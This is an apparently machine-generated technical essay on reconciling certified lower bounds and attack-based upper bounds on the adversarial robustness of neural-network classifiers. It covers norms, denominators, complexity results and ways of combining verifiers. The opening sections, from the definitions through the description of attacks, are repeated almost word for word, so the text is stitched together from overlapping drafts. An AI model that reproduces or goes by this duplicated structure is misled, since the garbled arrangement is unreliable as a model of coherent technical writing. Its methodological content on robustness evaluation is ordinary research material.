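# Judging which robustness estimate is more accurate when certified bounds and attack results disagree

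## What proofs, attacks and estimates each measure

A neural network that classifies images may change its answer when someone alters an image slightly, sometimes by less than a person would notice. Robustness is the network's tolerance of such alterations. Researchers measure it by proving that no alteration below some size can change the answer, by attacking the network and recording the smallest alteration that worked, or by sampling the network's behaviour near an input and extrapolating. The results often differ considerably.

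*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports three different robustness estimates for the same network. The network had two layers of 1,024 neurons each and was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, the paper estimates the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network mistake the digit for a particular wrong one, chosen at random. The average was 0.034 from a proof by linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), 0.071 from a sampling score called CLEVER, and 0.129 from an attack, nearly four times the lowest figure. The true value is unknown because exact computation was infeasible on a network of this size. All three numbers may still be correct outputs of methods that worked as intended.

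### The quantities at issue

An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the network's answer. The size of the alteration is usually measured with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.034 gives a distance of 0.034 in l-infinity, about 0.95 in l2 and about 27 in l1. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm. The figures in the opening case are in l-infinity.

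The minimum adversarial distortion, written r*, is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to one input that changes the network's answer. Each input has its own r*. The definition allows any wrong answer, but the opening case fixed one wrong digit per image, so its three averages concern a targeted version of r*. Reaching a particular wrong digit takes at least as large a change as reaching the nearest one, so these averages are higher than untargeted ones would be, but they can still be compared with each other.

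Many papers fix a radius in advance and report robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every allowed change of at most that radius. A correctly classified input counts towards robust accuracy when its r* is greater than the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robustness certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A wrong prediction can also be stable, so correctness has to be checked separately.

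### What each method returns, and how it errs

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that no change within the radius alters the answer or returns "unknown". It is sound if it never reports an input as robust when it is not. Because the radius allows infinitely many altered images, many verifiers use a relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler set of constraints that contains all its behaviour. Any property proved for this larger set also holds for the network. The proof can fail on a robust input because the larger set includes behaviour the network never produces, so "unknown" is not evidence of weakness. Repeating the test at different radii yields a certified lower bound L, the largest radius at which the proof succeeded. Weng and colleagues found their bounds by a binary search of at most 15 steps. A sound verifier's L is never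 above the true value, but it can be far below it. For the opening network, a cruder proof that multiplies one worst-case amplification factor per layer gave 0.0026, which is a valid lower bound but only a thirteenth of the equally valid linear-programming figure.

An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. If it succeeds, the size of the change it found is an upper bound U on r*, and anyone can check this by running the network on the altered image. The search may have missed a smaller change, so U is either exact or too high. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* describes attacks as heuristics for the minimisation problem that defines r*, and its experiments show that they sometimes "drastically overestimate" r*.

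## What proofs, attacks and estimates each measure

A neural network that classifies images may change its answer when someone alters an image slightly, sometimes by less than a person would notice. Robustness is the network's tolerance of such alterations. Researchers measure it by proving that no alteration below some size can change the answer, by attacking the network and recording the smallest alteration that changed its answer, or by sampling the network's behaviour near an input and extrapolating. These methods often give quite different numbers.

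*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example of estimates that disagree. It tested a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For 100 test images, it estimated how much the pixels would have to change before the network mistook the digit for one particular wrong digit, chosen at random. The average estimate was 0.034 from a proof by linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), 0.071 from a sampling score called CLEVER, and 0.129 from an attack. The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest, yet all three methods may have worked as intended. The true value is unknown because exact computation was infeasible on a network of this size.

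### The quantities at issue

An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the network's answer. Defining the smallest such alteration requires a measure of size, usually a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.034 is a change of 0.034 in l-infinity, about 0.95 in l2 and about 27 in l1. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm. The figures in the opening case are in l-infinity.

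The minimum adversarial distortion, r*, is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to an input that changes the network's answer. Each input has its own r*. The definition allows any wrong answer, but the opening case fixed one wrong digit per image, so its three averages are for a targeted version of r*. Reaching a particular wrong digit takes at least as large a change as reaching the nearest one, so these averages are higher than untargeted ones would be, but they can still be compared with each other.

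Much of the literature fixes a radius in advance and evaluates robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every allowed change of at most that radius. A correctly classified input counts towards robust accuracy when its r* is greater than the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robustness certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A stable prediction can still be wrong, so correctness has to be checked separately.

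### What each method returns, and how it errs

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either proves that no change within the radius alters the answer or returns "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies an input that isn't robust. Because infinitely many altered images lie within the radius, many verifiers use a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains all the network's behaviour, and prove the property for that larger set. The proof then holds for the network too. It can fail on a robust input because the larger set includes behaviour that the network never shows, so "unknown" is not evidence of weakness. Repeating the test at different radii yields a certified lower bound L, the largest radius at which the proof succeeded. Weng and colleagues found theirs by a binary search of at most 15 steps. A sound verifier's L is either exact or too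 low, sometimes by a lot. On the opening network, a cruder proof that multiplies one worst-case amplification factor per layer gave 0.0026, a thirteenth of the linear-programming figure, though both are valid lower bounds.

An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually by following the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. If it succeeds, the size of the change it found is an upper bound U on r*, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered image. The search may have missed a smaller change, so U is exact or too high. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) treats attacks as heuristics for the minimisation problem that defines r*, and warns that they sometimes "drastically overestimate" r*.

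At a fixed radius, an attack's result is the share of inputs that none of the attacks tried could break. This can overstate robustness, since a better attack might break more of them. The error can be large under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are so uninformative that gradient-based attacks stall even when an adversarial example is close by. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which defences without proofs work against the attacks of their day but later fail against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

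A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, an input within the allowed change that the network gets wrong. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built an early one for networks of ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Bisection on the radius narrows the range containing r*, because each proof raises L and each counterexample lowers U. Unless the software or its arithmetic is faulty, a finished run neither overestimates nor underestimates r*, and an unfinished run still gives the L and U it had reached. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that none with less distortion exist. They showed that adversarial retraining, a defence that trains the network on adversarial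 examples, raised the distortion needed to fool the network by a factor of 4.2. Attacks alone could not have shown whether the defence had made adversarial examples more distant or only harder to find.

Some estimates based on sampling offer no such proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called CLEVER, which starts from a theorem. Dividing the margin by which the winning class leads a rival by the fastest rate at which that margin can change near the input (a local Lipschitz constant) gives a lower bound on the distance to the rival class, as long as the result stays within the neighbourhood for which the rate holds. CLEVER estimates this rate from sampled gradients, so its score is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. If the samples miss the steepest place, the estimated rate can be too low and the score too high, possibly higher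 than r*. Even a perfect estimate of the rate would give only a lower bound, which may lie far below r*. An estimate without a guarantee (E), such as this one, can therefore err in either direction. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but it gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability and applies to a noise-averaged version of the classifier.

### Gaps and crossings

For one input and one norm, the guaranteed quantities stand in a fixed order:

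$$L \le r^* \le U$$

The order survives averaging over the same set of inputs. E has no assured place in it. At a fixed radius the corresponding order is

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

where certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier has proved robust. Suppose a network gets 960 of 1,000 test images right, a verifier proves 700 of those robust at the chosen radius, and an attack breaks 180 others. Certified accuracy is 70 per cent and accuracy under attack is 78 per cent. The remaining 80 images are undecided inputs, neither proved robust nor broken, and true robust accuracy lies anywhere from 70 to 78 per cent depending on how they would fall.

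The distance between a lower bound and a higher upper bound is called a gap, and the two bounds do not contradict each other. In the opening case, the proof rules out successful changes up to size 0.034, the attack found successful changes of size 0.129, and neither method has established anything about the sizes in between. Narrowing a gap takes a tighter proof, a stronger attack or more computing time.

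A crossing is a claimed lower bound that exceeds an upper bound for the same quantity. If someone reports a proof that no change of up to 0.05 fools the network on a certain image, and an attack has fooled it on that image with a change of 0.04, at least one claim is false. Someone has to find the error, since more computing time will not resolve the contradiction. The error may be in the verifier, in the attack's output, or in a mismatch between the two set-ups, such as a different norm or a different copy of the network. Averaging the two bounds, as if this were an ordinary gap, produces a meaningless number.

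### Why the exact value is seldom available

Complete verifiers close every gap on small networks by computing r* itself, but the number of cases makes this hard on larger ones. Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive makes the network linear, and linear programming can then solve that case quickly, but n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs.

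Those networks had five inputs, and images have far more. When Weng and colleagues ran Reluplex on MNIST, it took an average of 38 seconds per image for a network with two layers of 20 neurons, and 11.6 hours for one with three. Verification software has improved since 2018, but theoretical results suggest that no method will be fast on every network.

Katz and colleagues stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known algorithm solves any of them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the published proof. One part of the original proof relied on guessing a suitable input and checking it, but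 didn't show that an input short enough to write down always exists. The repaired version relies on guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive, then using linear programming for the rest. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. Deciding whether every input is safe is the complementary problem, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks four neurons wide. A counterexample is short evidence that anyone can check, but nobody knows a form of evidence for robustness that is equally short on every network.

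Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum l1 distortion of a ReLU network with n neurons within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows. Under the same assumption, no fast verifier can guarantee that r* in the l1 norm is always at most twice its lower bound L, which would show users how far L might fall below r*. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growth with n and doesn't give a factor for any particular network size.

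Their proof encodes the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given family that together contain every element of a list. In the simplest version, each network input stands for a set and each hidden neuron for an element, and the output switches on only when the chosen sets cover every element. Switching on one input adds one unit of l1 distortion, so the smallest adversarial change corresponds to the smallest cover. The result also rules out the same guarantee for fast attacks, because multiplying an L that is within a known factor of r* by that factor gives a U within the same factor, and dividing such a U by the factor gives an L.

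The Lipschitz constant, which can be used to bound robustness, is also hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites proofs that approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks.

These are all worst-case results. They rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every network, but a given trained network may still be easy to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves a similar result for networks with small Gaussian noise added to every weight and bias. Under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, even with one hidden layer, so the hardness does not depend on exact weight values. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks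 are hard, and notes that verification competitions show both steady progress and wide differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The practical test for a particular network is to run a complete verifier with a time limit and count the inputs that remain undecided.

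## Checking that the numbers measure the same thing

The order L ≤ r* ≤ U holds only if L and U bound the same r*. The value of r* depends on the network, the input, the changes an attacker may make, the norm used to measure them, and which wrong answers count. If L and U differ in any of these, correct bounds can appear to cross, and the gap between them can look much wider or narrower than it is. Comparing the settings usually takes minutes, while tightening a bound can take days of computing.

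### The network

The network here means everything between the input that the attacker changes and the final answer, including preprocessing. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) certified a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. They added noise to images of 64 × 64 pixels, then enlarged them to the model's input size of 384 × 384. Their certified radii, which averaged 2.152 for the best method, are l2 distances on the small images. Brightening a small image uniformly by an l2 distance of 1 brightens the enlarged image by a distance of 6, because it has 36 times as many pixels. An attack on the large image can also make changes that enlarging a small image could not produce, and success with such changes doesn't contradict the certificate.

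Quantization, which stores a network's weights at lower precision to save memory, also changes the function the network computes. Someone who proves robustness for a 32-bit network and attacks its 8-bit version has a lower bound for one network and an upper bound for another. The upper bound also applies to the 32-bit network if that network misclassifies the same altered image, which is easy to check. Getting a lower bound for the 8-bit network requires running the verifier again. The same problem arises when an attack targets a base network but the certificate belongs to its smoothed version, and on a tiny scale when two runs of one network round floating-point numbers differently.

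### Norm, radius and input range

A proof for one set of changes also holds for every smaller set inside it. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed accuracy under attack as long as every change open to the attack lies inside the set that the proof covers. With different norms, this takes some arithmetic. For a change δ to an input with d adjustable values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

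The two norms are equal when only one value changes, and they differ most, by a factor of √d, when all values change by the same amount. The largest l-infinity ball that fits inside an l2 ball of radius r therefore has radius r/√d. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. An l2 certificate of 0.5 then covers l-infinity changes up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or about 2.3/255.

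Suppose an attack fools the network on the same image with an l-infinity change of 8/255, or 0.031. If we ignore the norms, the lower bound of 0.5 appears to exceed the upper bound of 0.031 by a factor of 16. When both are expressed in l-infinity terms, the lower bound is 0.0090, which is below the upper bound, as expected.

An l2 certificate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers every change an l-infinity attack can make if the attack's limit is at most 2.3/255. If the attack breaks a certified image within that limit, one of the two claims is false. Above 2.3/255, the attack can make changes that the certificate doesn't cover, so breaking a certified image may not contradict the certificate. At 8/255, the altered image can be as far as 1.74 from the original in l2. Anyone with the altered image can measure its actual l2 distance, though, and a distance of 0.5 or less is still a contradiction. Converting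 in the other direction is even more restrictive, since an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 is only guaranteed to cover l2 changes up to 0.031.

An l2 certificate converted to l-infinity is valid but often very loose, because the l-infinity ball touches the surface of the l2 ball only at its corners. A network with a converted bound of 2.3/255 may well withstand 8/255, so converted bounds are a poor way to rank networks by l-infinity robustness.

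All sizes must also be on the same scale. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 measured after the division is 0.025 on the original scale. An attack that pushes pixels outside their permitted range does not refute a certificate that covers only valid images.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports two CIFAR-10 results for HyCAS, a classifier that adds random noise inside the network. Its certified accuracy is 44.3 per cent at an l2 radius of 0.75, and its accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack is 70.1 per cent at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The certificate covers l-infinity changes only up to about 3.5/255, so the two figures, 26 points apart, do not bound the same quantity. Covering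 all l-infinity changes up to 8/255 takes an l2 radius of 1.74. Certified accuracy is 23.4 per cent at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5 per cent at 2.0, so the figure at 1.74 must lie between them. The gap at 8/255 is therefore 47 to 58 points, about twice the original difference.

Even this assumes that both figures describe the same network. The appendix gives separate training procedures, with Gaussian noise for the certified results and adversarial examples for the attack results, so the weights may differ. Dhar and colleagues also certified only every fifth test image, 2,000 in total. Chance could move the certified figure by about 2 points with a sample of that size, which is small compared with the other differences.

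Dhar and colleagues also plot certified l2 accuracy and empirical l-infinity accuracy together for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At small radii, the empirical curve lies well above the certified one. They take this to confirm that certificates are pessimistic, but a weak attack would produce the same gap. They attribute the wider gap at large radii to the difference in norms, and the arithmetic supports this. At ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 pixels, a certificate with an l2 radius of 2.0 covers all l-infinity changes only up to about 1.3/255.

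Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both fall on any fixed network as the allowed change grows, so the downward slope of the curves is not evidence of the trade-off they describe between certified radius and empirical robustness. In their own ablation, which adds the components of HyCAS one at a time, certified accuracy rises from 32.4 to 44.3 per cent while accuracy under attack rises from 57.5 to 70.1. Comparing each measure with itself across versions of a model is sound and needs no conversion between norms.

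### Which wrong answers count

A targeted bound, which concerns one particular wrong answer, can seem to contradict an untargeted one. Suppose the smallest change that turns a handwritten 4 into a 9 is 0.05, and the smallest that turns it into a 0 is 0.20. A verifier proves that no change up to 0.12 produces a 0, and an untargeted attack produces a 9 with a change of 0.06. The targeted lower bound is twice the untargeted upper bound, but both are correct. An untargeted lower bound requires certifying the image against all nine wrong digits and taking the smallest of the nine radii. A successful targeted attack also gives an untargeted upper bound without any adjustment.

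Because a regression model outputs a number, a robustness estimate must specify how far the prediction has to move to count as a failure, and from what starting point. In another experiment, Zhang and Frank certified a model that predicts the angle by which a handwritten digit has turned, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Their certificate limits movement from the smoothed model's prediction, whereas α-smoothing, an earlier method, measures movement from the unsmoothed model's prediction. The two guarantees therefore cover different events, which may explain part of the difference between their mean certified radii, 0.210 for the new method and 0.120 for α-smoothing.

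### Test inputs and denominators

Robust accuracy counts misclassified inputs as failures, but many attack results leave them out. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, a verifier certifies 640 of those, and an attack succeeds on 150 of the remaining 160. Over all images, certified accuracy is 64 per cent and accuracy under attack is 65 per cent, so the two results are consistent. If certified accuracy is instead measured over only the correctly classified images, it rises to 80 per cent, and the certified lower bound appears to exceed the upper bound from the attack.

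Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, reports figures with the opposite mismatch. Li certified smoothed language models that sort network traffic into normal activity and several kinds of intrusion. The certificates cover only changes to features that an intruder controls directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The CIC-IDS-2018 data set has 14 such features and HIKARI-2021 has 25, and these counts are the values of d for converting norms. As a consistency check, Li also ran transfer attacks, which test the model on changes computed against a different model. The attack results are shares of the correctly classified inputs under an l-infinity limit of 0.05, while the certified accuracies are shares of all inputs at an l2 radius of 0.05.

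Li's other results are enough to correct both mismatches. Multiplying the attack result by the smoothed model's accuracy (79 per cent on CIC-IDS-2018 and 88 per cent on HIKARI-2021) converts it to a share of all inputs. Li also gives certified accuracy at 0.187 and 0.250, the l2 radii that cover an l-infinity limit of 0.05.

| Data set | Unbroken, share of correct inputs | Unbroken, share of all inputs (approximate) | Certified at l2 radius 0.05 | Certified at the radius that covers the attack |
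|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 91.4% | 72% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 98.4% | 87% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

Correcting the denominator narrows each gap, and correcting the norm widens it. Together, the corrections shrink the gap on CIC-IDS-2018 from 24 points to about 17 and widen the gap on HIKARI-2021 from 17 to about 22, so the direction of the net error is hard to predict.

Li points out both mismatches and does not claim that the comparison proves the certificates sound. The comparison also could not have exposed an unsound certificate, because the attack on CIC-IDS-2018 could make l2 changes nearly four times as large as the certified radius of 0.05. Even results in the reverse order would not have contradicted the certificates. A real test would check whether the attack broke any inputs certified at a radius of 0.187 or more.

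Li also suggests that the margin is large because each certificate uses only 200 noise samples, and that more samples would narrow it. But going from 200 to 1,000 samples raised certified accuracy by only 0.6 points for the CIC-IDS-2018 model in the table and 4.1 points for the HIKARI-2021 model.

The same check at an attack limit of 0.15 is even less informative. On CIC-IDS-2018, a certificate needs an l2 radius of 0.56 to cover that limit, but with 200 samples at the chosen noise level, no certificate can exceed about 0.46. On HIKARI-2021, the share of unbroken inputs rose from 98.4 per cent at the smaller limit to 100 per cent. True robustness cannot rise with the limit, because the larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does. Either the attack missed changes that would have succeeded, or noise in the smoothed model's votes affected the count.

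### Averages and failed attacks

The mean of L can exceed the mean of U when they are taken over different sets of inputs, even if every individual bound is right. Take nine inputs with r* = 1, L = 0.9 and U = 1.1, and a tenth with r* = 5 and L = 4, on which the attack fails. The mean L over all ten is 1.21, which seems to contradict the mean U of 1.1 over the successful attacks. Over the nine inputs that have both bounds, the mean L is 0.9, below the mean U of 1.1.

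Attacks tend to fail on the most robust inputs, so leaving failures out usually makes the mean U too low for the whole set. Entering the search limit in their place doesn't solve this, because a failed search gives no upper bound. If the attack in the example searched only up to 3, the mean U would become 1.29, which is still below the true mean r* of 1.4. The median is safer. Counting the failure as larger than every success gives a median U of 1.1, against a median L of 0.9. Alternatively, the distance to any valid input that the network already classifies differently is an upper bound, though often a very loose one.

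Zhang and Frank compared certified radii with attack radii on 100 rotated digits. For each image, they searched radii up to 5.0 for the largest at which a gradient attack could not move the smoothed prediction by more than 10 degrees. They left out the 18 images on which the search reached that limit. On the other 82, the attack radius was on average 3.41 times the certified one. This is the mean of the individual ratios; dividing the mean radii, 0.504 by 0.146, gives 3.45. The two figures are close here, but one image with a tiny certified radius can greatly raise the mean of the ratios while barely changing the ratio of the means.

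Including the 18 omitted images raises the mean ratio of attack radius to certified radius considerably. The mean certified radius is 0.156 over all 100 images and 0.146 over the other 82, so it must be about 0.20 over the 18. Their attack radii are at least 5.0, so their mean ratio is at least about 25, which brings the mean over all 100 to at least 7. But that figure isn't a better estimate of how loose the certificates are. The limit of 5.0 is ten times the mean attack radius on the other images, so the search may have stalled on some of the 18.

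The paper calls the certificates for these 18 images "definitively sound", but a failed search cannot establish that. The paper also says in its appendix that an imperfect search would make the attack radius too small. By the paper's own definition, it would make the radius too large, because the search moves to a larger radius whenever it fails to find a harmful change.

The 3.41 therefore describes the typical gap between the two methods on images where the attack worked, not across the whole test set. It does not show which method is further from r*. On two of the images, the certified radius was larger than the attack radius, by factors of 2.6 and 1.5, which can be seen only in the individual values.

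### A checklist

A crossing that remains after these steps is a contradiction that needs an explanation.

1. Run the attack's altered inputs through the exact network that the certificate covers, including its preprocessing.
2. Put all sizes on one input scale, and check that both methods allow changes to the same features over the same range.
3. Measure each altered input in the certificate's norm. If only summary figures are available, convert the certificate and check that it covers the attack's limit.
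4. Match the target class or, for regression, the tolerance and the prediction from which it runs.
5. Recalculate every percentage over the same list of test inputs, counting misclassified ones as failures.
6. Compare L and U input by input before averaging, and record each failed attack as having no upper bound.

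## Ordering estimates by the logic of nested bounds

If L and U bound the same r*, their order shows which estimate is more accurate in some cases but not in others. Accuracy here means closeness to r*, which is usually unknown.

### What the order settles

The larger of two sound lower bounds is nearer to r*, because if L₁ < L₂ ≤ r*, then r* − L₂ < r* − L₁. In the opening case, the linear-programming bound of 0.034 is therefore more accurate than the cruder bound of 0.0026, whatever r* is.

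The smaller of two upper bounds on r* is closer to r*, because if r* ≤ U₁ < U₂, then U₁ − r* < U₂ − r*. An attack that succeeded with a change of 0.10 would therefore give a more accurate estimate than the 0.129 in the opening case.

No such rule compares L with U. L is nearer exactly when r* − L < U − r*, which rearranges to

$$r^* < \frac{L+U}{2}$$

In the opening case, the midpoint between the proof's average and the attack's average is 0.0815. The proof's average is closer to the average r* if the average r* is below 0.0815, and the attack's is closer if it is above. The bounds allow either case.

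A later result can show which estimate is closer even if r* remains unknown. The same rules apply to robust accuracy, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. On one MNIST network, with l2 changes of up to 0.25, a gradient attack left 98.5 per cent of test images correctly classified, while an existing verifier, SDP-CROWN, certified only 33 per cent. The paper's new verifier certified 96.5 per cent, which is above the 65.75 per cent midpoint between those figures, so the attack's figure was closer to the true robust accuracy. It was at most 2 points too high, while SDP-CROWN's was at least 63.5 points too low.

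### Guesses between the bounds

An estimate E between L and U has an error of at most max(E − L, U − E), because the possible value of r* furthest from E is at one end of the interval. The two distances add up to U − L, so the larger is at least half of that, and exactly half when E is the midpoint. In the opening case, CLEVER's 0.071 is guaranteed to be within 0.058 of the true average and the midpoint within 0.0475, so the midpoint has the better guarantee even though it uses only the bounds. CLEVER may still be closer to the true average, but we can't tell from the bounds alone.

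E is nearer to r* than U is exactly when r* is below the midpoint of E and U, (E + U)/2. Likewise, E is nearer than L exactly when r* > (L + E)/2. In the opening case, CLEVER's average is therefore the nearest of the three if the true average lies between 0.0525 and 0.100.

That range is half as long as the gap for any E between L and U, since (E + U)/2 − (L + E)/2 = (U − L)/2. Even a number picked at random from the gap would be nearest over a range of that length, so judging an estimate's accuracy takes other evidence, such as tests on networks small enough for r* to be known.

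### When relative error matters

An error of 0.02 is serious if r* is 0.03 and minor if r* is 0.3, so relative error, |E − r*|/r*, is often more useful. Dividing by r* doesn't change which of two estimates is nearer, because the same r* divides both errors, but it does change the best guess. An E that is too high has a relative error of at most E/L − 1, and an E that is too low has one of at most 1 − E/U. Setting these equal gives the harmonic mean:

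$$E = \frac{2LU}{L+U}, \qquad \text{worst relative error} = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

In the opening case this is 0.054, which is within 58 per cent of the true average. The ordinary midpoint could be 140 per cent too high.

Someone who considers half of r* and twice r* equally bad estimates should measure the factor between E and r* instead. The best guess is then the geometric mean, √(LU), which is 0.066 here and within a factor of 1.95 of the true value. By this measure, L is nearer than U when r* is below 0.066. For any r* between 0.066 and 0.0815, L is nearer by distance and U is nearer by factor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the geometric mean to search for the smallest provable bound on the difference between two networks. Each new trial value is the geometric mean of the largest value the verifier failed to prove and the smallest it proved.

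### Combining results input by input

With several verifiers or attacks, it is best to take the largest L and the smallest U for each input before averaging. Suppose one verifier gives lower bounds of 0.02 and 0.08 on two images, averaging 0.05, and another gives 0.05 and 0.03, averaging 0.04. Taking the larger bound on each image gives 0.05 and 0.08, which average 0.065. This is a sound lower bound on the average r*, because each chosen value is at most its image's r*. It can't be lower than either verifier's average, because no chosen value is lower than either verifier's bound on that image.

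For certified accuracy, an input counts as robust if any sound verifier proves it robust. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) run a fast verifier on every input and a slower one on those the first fails to certify. In their MNIST example, a linear-programming verifier certified 14 per cent of inputs, a much slower semidefinite-programming verifier certified 22 per cent, and the two together certified 36 per cent, against an upper bound of 48 per cent. The two verifiers therefore certified no inputs in common. This is surprising because the semidefinite verifier is usually tighter, but Maleki and Adibi explain that its solver often failed to converge.

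Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, combine attacks in the same way. Their networks label every pixel of an image, and the paper bounds the share of pixels still labelled correctly after the worst allowed change. They ran three attacks on 500 pet photographs, kept the lowest share for each photograph, and averaged these shares to get an upper bound. The gap between this and their certified lower bound seemed to widen as the allowed change grew, which they attribute to looseness in both bounds.

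Taking the largest lower bound L is risky because it favours bounds that are too high, so one unsound verifier can make the combined bound invalid. The rule also applies only to bounds on the same quantity. If a verifier splits the allowed changes into regions and computes a lower bound on the network's worst margin in each, the bound for the whole set is the smallest of these, since the worst change may lie in any region.

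### An example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose Model A is tested at a fixed radius, with these results:

| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 150 |
| Classified correctly, then broken by an attack | 330 |
| Unbroken and proved robust | 410 |
| Unbroken but not proved robust (undecided) | 110 |

The model classifies 850 inputs correctly, and 520 of those remain correctly classified under attack. Its robust accuracy on this test set is between 41.0 and 52.0 per cent. Certified accuracy is closer to the true value if fewer than 55 of the undecided inputs are robust, and accuracy under attack is closer if more than 55 are. The midpoint, 46.5 per cent, is at most 5.5 percentage points from the true value.

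If a longer attack then breaks 40 of the undecided inputs, the interval shrinks to between 41.0 and 48.0 per cent, and its midpoint, 44.5, is at most 3.5 points from the true figure. The new midpoint may still be less accurate than the old one. If the other 70 undecided inputs are all robust, the true figure is 48.0 per cent, so the old midpoint was 1.5 points too low and the new one is 3.5 points too low. The narrower interval is nevertheless more informative, because it excludes only values now known to be wrong, though it doesn't show which end is nearer the true figure.

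### Comparing verifiers

Maleki and Adibi describe two ways to compare verifiers, by bound tightness and by certified accuracy, which is more common. Bound tightness compares the numerical bounds that different methods give for the same input, network and radius. These bounds are usually on the worst margin, the smallest lead that the correct class has over a rival under any allowed change. A positive lower bound on this margin for every rival proves robustness.

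*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far bounds were from the exact worst margin on ten MNIST images. It tested CROWN, a fast method that passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer, and α-CROWN, which also optimises those bounds. At an l-infinity radius of 0.01, the lower bounds were off by an average of 0.472 for CROWN and 0.467 for α-CROWN. At 0.1, the errors were 42.7 and 35.5. At the larger radius, the upper bound from the paper's own optimiser was far closer in this test, with an error of 0.43.

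Relative error can mislead here because it divides by the exact margin, which can be close to zero. Li and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, the average error of a gradient attack's upper bound rose from 0.17 at radius 0.01 to 0.204 at radius 0.03, while the average relative error rose from 0.32 to 5.78. The averages at 0.03 imply that at least one exact margin was smaller than 0.036.

A tighter margin bound raises certified accuracy only if it changes the bound on some images from negative to positive. In a test on 512 MNIST images reported in *Veriphi* (2026), CROWN certified 62 per cent, while α-CROWN and its refinement, β-CROWN, each certified 65 per cent. The paper suggests that tighter bounds may not always be worth the extra time. That advice would have been poor for an MNIST network on which α-CROWN certified no images and β-CROWN certified 2.5 per cent, while Chiu and colleagues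 certified 96.5 per cent.

Chiu and colleagues also average the margin bounds over 20 images and nine wrong classes, and plot the result against the radius. They take the average certified radius to be the radius at which the averaged bound reaches zero, but the two can differ considerably. If the bound is 1 − r for one image and 1 − 9r for another, the certified radii are 1 and 0.11, which average 0.56. The averaged bound, 1 − 5r, reaches zero at 0.2.

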